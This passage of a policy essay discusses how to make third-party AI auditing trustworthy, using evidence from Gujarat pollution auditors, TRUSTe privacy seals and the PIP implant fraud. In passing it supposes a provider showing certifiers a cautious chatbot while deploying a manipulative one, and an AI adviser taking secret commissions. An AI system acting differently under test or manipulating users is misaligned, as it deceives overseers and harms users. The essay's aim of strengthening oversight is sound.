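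None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risks, such as an AI system causing more than 50 deaths, so they would do little for someone whose AI debt adviser takes secret commissions. Supporters say a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to check for other harms later.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company picks its own auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative on 473 plants, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

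About half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

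Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles such as soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors had invented them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest under the new one. Their technical skill was the same in both, so the incentives must explain the difference. The plants responded by cutting average pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

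The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. It also had advantages that AI auditing lacks. An engineer can measure the same chimney twice and compare the numbers, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a chatbot manipulated someone. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and OpenAI's four evaluators have different specialities, so a regulator could not simply assign auditors at random. The regulator could still choose the auditor itself and send someone else to repeat part of the work.

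### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's plants, but when certification is voluntary, the companies that apply may be the ones with the most to hide.

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from an American organisation called TRUSTe. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using data from automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He reported that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. Simple hobby pages rarely have a seal, but that didn't fully explain the gap, which remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

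Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to take part. Suppose that a seal costs a website $5,000. A well-known honest shop gains only $3,000 from it, because customers trust the shop already, but an obscure and dishonest one gains $20,000. (These numbers are invented.) If the certifier passes 90% of dishonest applicants, the dishonest shop compares the cost with its expected gain:

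0.90 × $20,000 = $18,000

The dishonest shop applies and the honest shop doesn't. If a stricter certifier passes only 10% of dishonest applicants, the dishonest shop's expected gain falls to $2,000 and it stays away too. The honest shop still has no reason to apply unless the seal becomes cheaper or more valuable. The seal's value to honest shops should rise as customers learn that dishonest shops rarely get it.

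TRUSTe's record suggests that a lax label for AI services could worsen the market that the Forum on Information and Democracy hopes to repair. The certifier also has a reason to be lax, because it loses a fee each time it refuses to certify. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

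### The breast implants that nobody tested

In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had received its implants.

PIP had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that acted as its notified body, the same kind of assessor that the EU AI Act uses. TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's quality system and its design documents, which described a compliant implant. It also visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, which gave staff time to hide the illegal gel that PIP was actually using.

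PIP went bankrupt, so some of the women sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, and had to act only if evidence suggested that a product might not comply. But without such checks, a certifier is unlikely to come across that evidence. French courts disagreed about the certifier's responsibility, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found it negligent.

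The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. An AI company could deceive a certifier much as PIP did. It might submit a cautious version of its chatbot for testing and give customers a more manipulative one, or adopt a policy of deleting conversations but keep them.

### Payment, access and repeat tests

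An AI provider should not be able to choose its certifier or threaten the certifier's income. Providers could pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body could assign each provider a certifier and pay the certifier from the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a similar body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the federation compares the present arrangement with the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a good rating. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment.

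However, the state is not necessarily neutral when it pays certifiers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal centre for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A government could send a hostile auditor to a company it dislikes, or a gentle one to a company it depends on. The body that assigns certifiers should therefore have fixed terms for its board and publish its rules for choosing them.

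Whoever pays the certifier, it needs a legal right to see what its task requires for as long as the certificate lasts, so that the provider doesn't control its access. To check protection against misuse, it may need access to the safeguards and to the model with them switched off. To check for exploitation, it needs records of real conversations and prices. Some checks should be unannounced. The certifier would also need strong security and a duty of confidentiality.

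Somebody should then repeat a sample of the certifier's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. How large the sample should be depends partly on how many clients the certifier has. Suppose that each client pays it $500,000 a year, and that an honest failure gives a client a 50% chance of leaving. Honesty then costs the certifier $250,000 on average. If a re-check exposes a false pass, the certifier loses its licence and all its clients. A false pass therefore pays only if the chance of getting caught is below a certain level:

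With 20 clients: $250,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 2.5%

With 2 clients: $250,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 25%

A certifier with many small clients has a lot to lose, so rare re-checks may keep it honest. A specialist that depends on two frontier developers would need re-checks ten times as likely to catch dishonesty. Assigning certifiers centrally would reduce the temptation for both to be dishonest, because clients could no longer switch certifiers.

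Because AI products change quickly, a certificate should also name the version that the certifier tested. A new model, a change to the safeguards or a new source of revenue should trigger fresh tests. The certifier could rerun only its automated tests after a small update and save interviews, expert review and searches of company records for larger ones. If a provider releases an untested version, the certificate should lapse for that version.

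### Failures, liability and withdrawal

A provider that can hide a failed assessment can keep trying until it passes. Suppose that each certifier has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe product, and that the provider quietly tries three of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is:

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

A provider that failed with some certifiers and passed with another would advertise the pass and never mention the failures. Publishing every completed assessment would end the advantage of trying several certifiers, even if providers could still choose among them. SB 813 requires independent verification organizations to report their methods and funding each year, but not which companies failed. A public summary can leave out instructions that would help an attacker, as long as the regulator gets the full version.

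Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their work. Sharing is especially useful for AI, where the methods are new and one laboratory may have missed an obvious test.

Certifiers should have to compensate people harmed by their negligence, and carry enough insurance to do so. The PIP case shows why, because the manufacturer had no money left when its customers needed it. Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests that AI companies can fail just as suddenly. Liability should cover only careless work, because even a competent certifier can miss a rare fault. If certifiers had to pay for every harm a frontier model caused, few insurers would cover them, and certifiers might refuse the riskiest products, which most need testing.

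Someone must also be able to withdraw a certificate quickly. If a tool poses a serious danger, the certifier should suspend its certificate at once and tell customers directly, then hear the provider's side within days. For lesser faults, such as an out-of-date privacy notice, the certifier should set a deadline for repair. A hospital that relies on a certified tool needs time to replace it unless the tool is hurting patients.

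Withdrawing a model's certificate does not shut the model down. California's November report proposes a separate power to order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger has passed, and the developer could ask a court to block it. Those limits would address much of the criticism of the federal order against Fable 5, which had no end date. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would need verified ways to shut down their own models.

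### Who can afford a certificate

All this would be expensive, and small providers would find it hardest to afford. Suppose a full assessment costs $100,000. That is a fifth of a charity's $500,000 budget, but 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales. If both instead paid a levy of 0.02% of income, the charity would pay $100 and the company $200,000, which would cover both assessments.

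Large companies will object that they are subsidising competitors. But they would partly be paying for the extra work they cause, since a fault in a service with 100 million users can do more damage than one in a charity's debt adviser. Income is still a crude measure of risk, because a small firm can build a dangerous hacking tool, so the levy should depend on income but the depth of testing should depend on risk.

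Certifiers can also avoid testing the same thing twice. If a charity builds its adviser on a certified model, the certifier could accept the model's existing results and test only what the charity added, such as its instructions, data and advertising. SB 813 directs the agency to accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. The agency should apply this rule narrowly and not accept, for example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a chatbot gives good advice.

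Low-risk services, such as a library's AI tool for finding books, could rely on self-declarations and occasional spot checks.

### Too few auditors

Auditing AI takes a wide range of skills. Jefferson Public Radio describes guidelines for policymakers, co-written by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which call for experts in fields from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health. The guidelines also advise auditors to examine a company's internal incentives, which requires different training. If California made audits compulsory for every company tomorrow, many would wait years for an auditor or hire whoever was available.

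The EU has had problems because its rules arrived before the standards and assessors they rely on. But waiting for a mature profession would slow its growth, because few people will train as AI auditors until somebody needs them. A government could first require certification for the most dangerous models and the services most likely to exploit people, then extend the requirement as the number of certifiers grows. It could also pay universities to develop tests that any certifier may use. California's early deadline for IVO criteria helps because would-be auditors will learn what the state expects before audits become compulsory.

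Compulsory audits can also encourage companies to do the minimum. O'Shaughnessy warns that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes when a company sees the audit only as a legal requirement. That is another reason for unannounced tests and graded results, but it isn't a strong reason to keep audits voluntary, because the companies that would welcome an auditor's advice are probably not the ones that most need an inspection.

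### Capture by large companies

Large AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and they can afford to send engineers to every standards meeting. Under SB 813, the agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The competitors may stop one another from writing a standard around a single company's product, but they may still agree on standards that suit them all, such as weak tests for manipulation or expensive paperwork that keeps newcomers out.

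The agency must also consult start-ups, consumer groups, unions and academics as appropriate, but a charity with four employees can't spend months on working groups unpaid. Some of the levy could pay such groups to take part. The body that approves the final criteria should deny AI companies a veto, as the Forum on Information and Democracy proposes for its own label.

Certifiers can become captured as well, particularly if their staff hope to work for the companies they inspect. California could restore the 12-month waiting period that its legislature removed from AB 1405. In a field this small, that would make some experts reluctant to become auditors, so certifiers would have to pay them well enough to stay. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have urged companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. An auditor that kept quiet about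 a serious fault would then risk another group reporting it.
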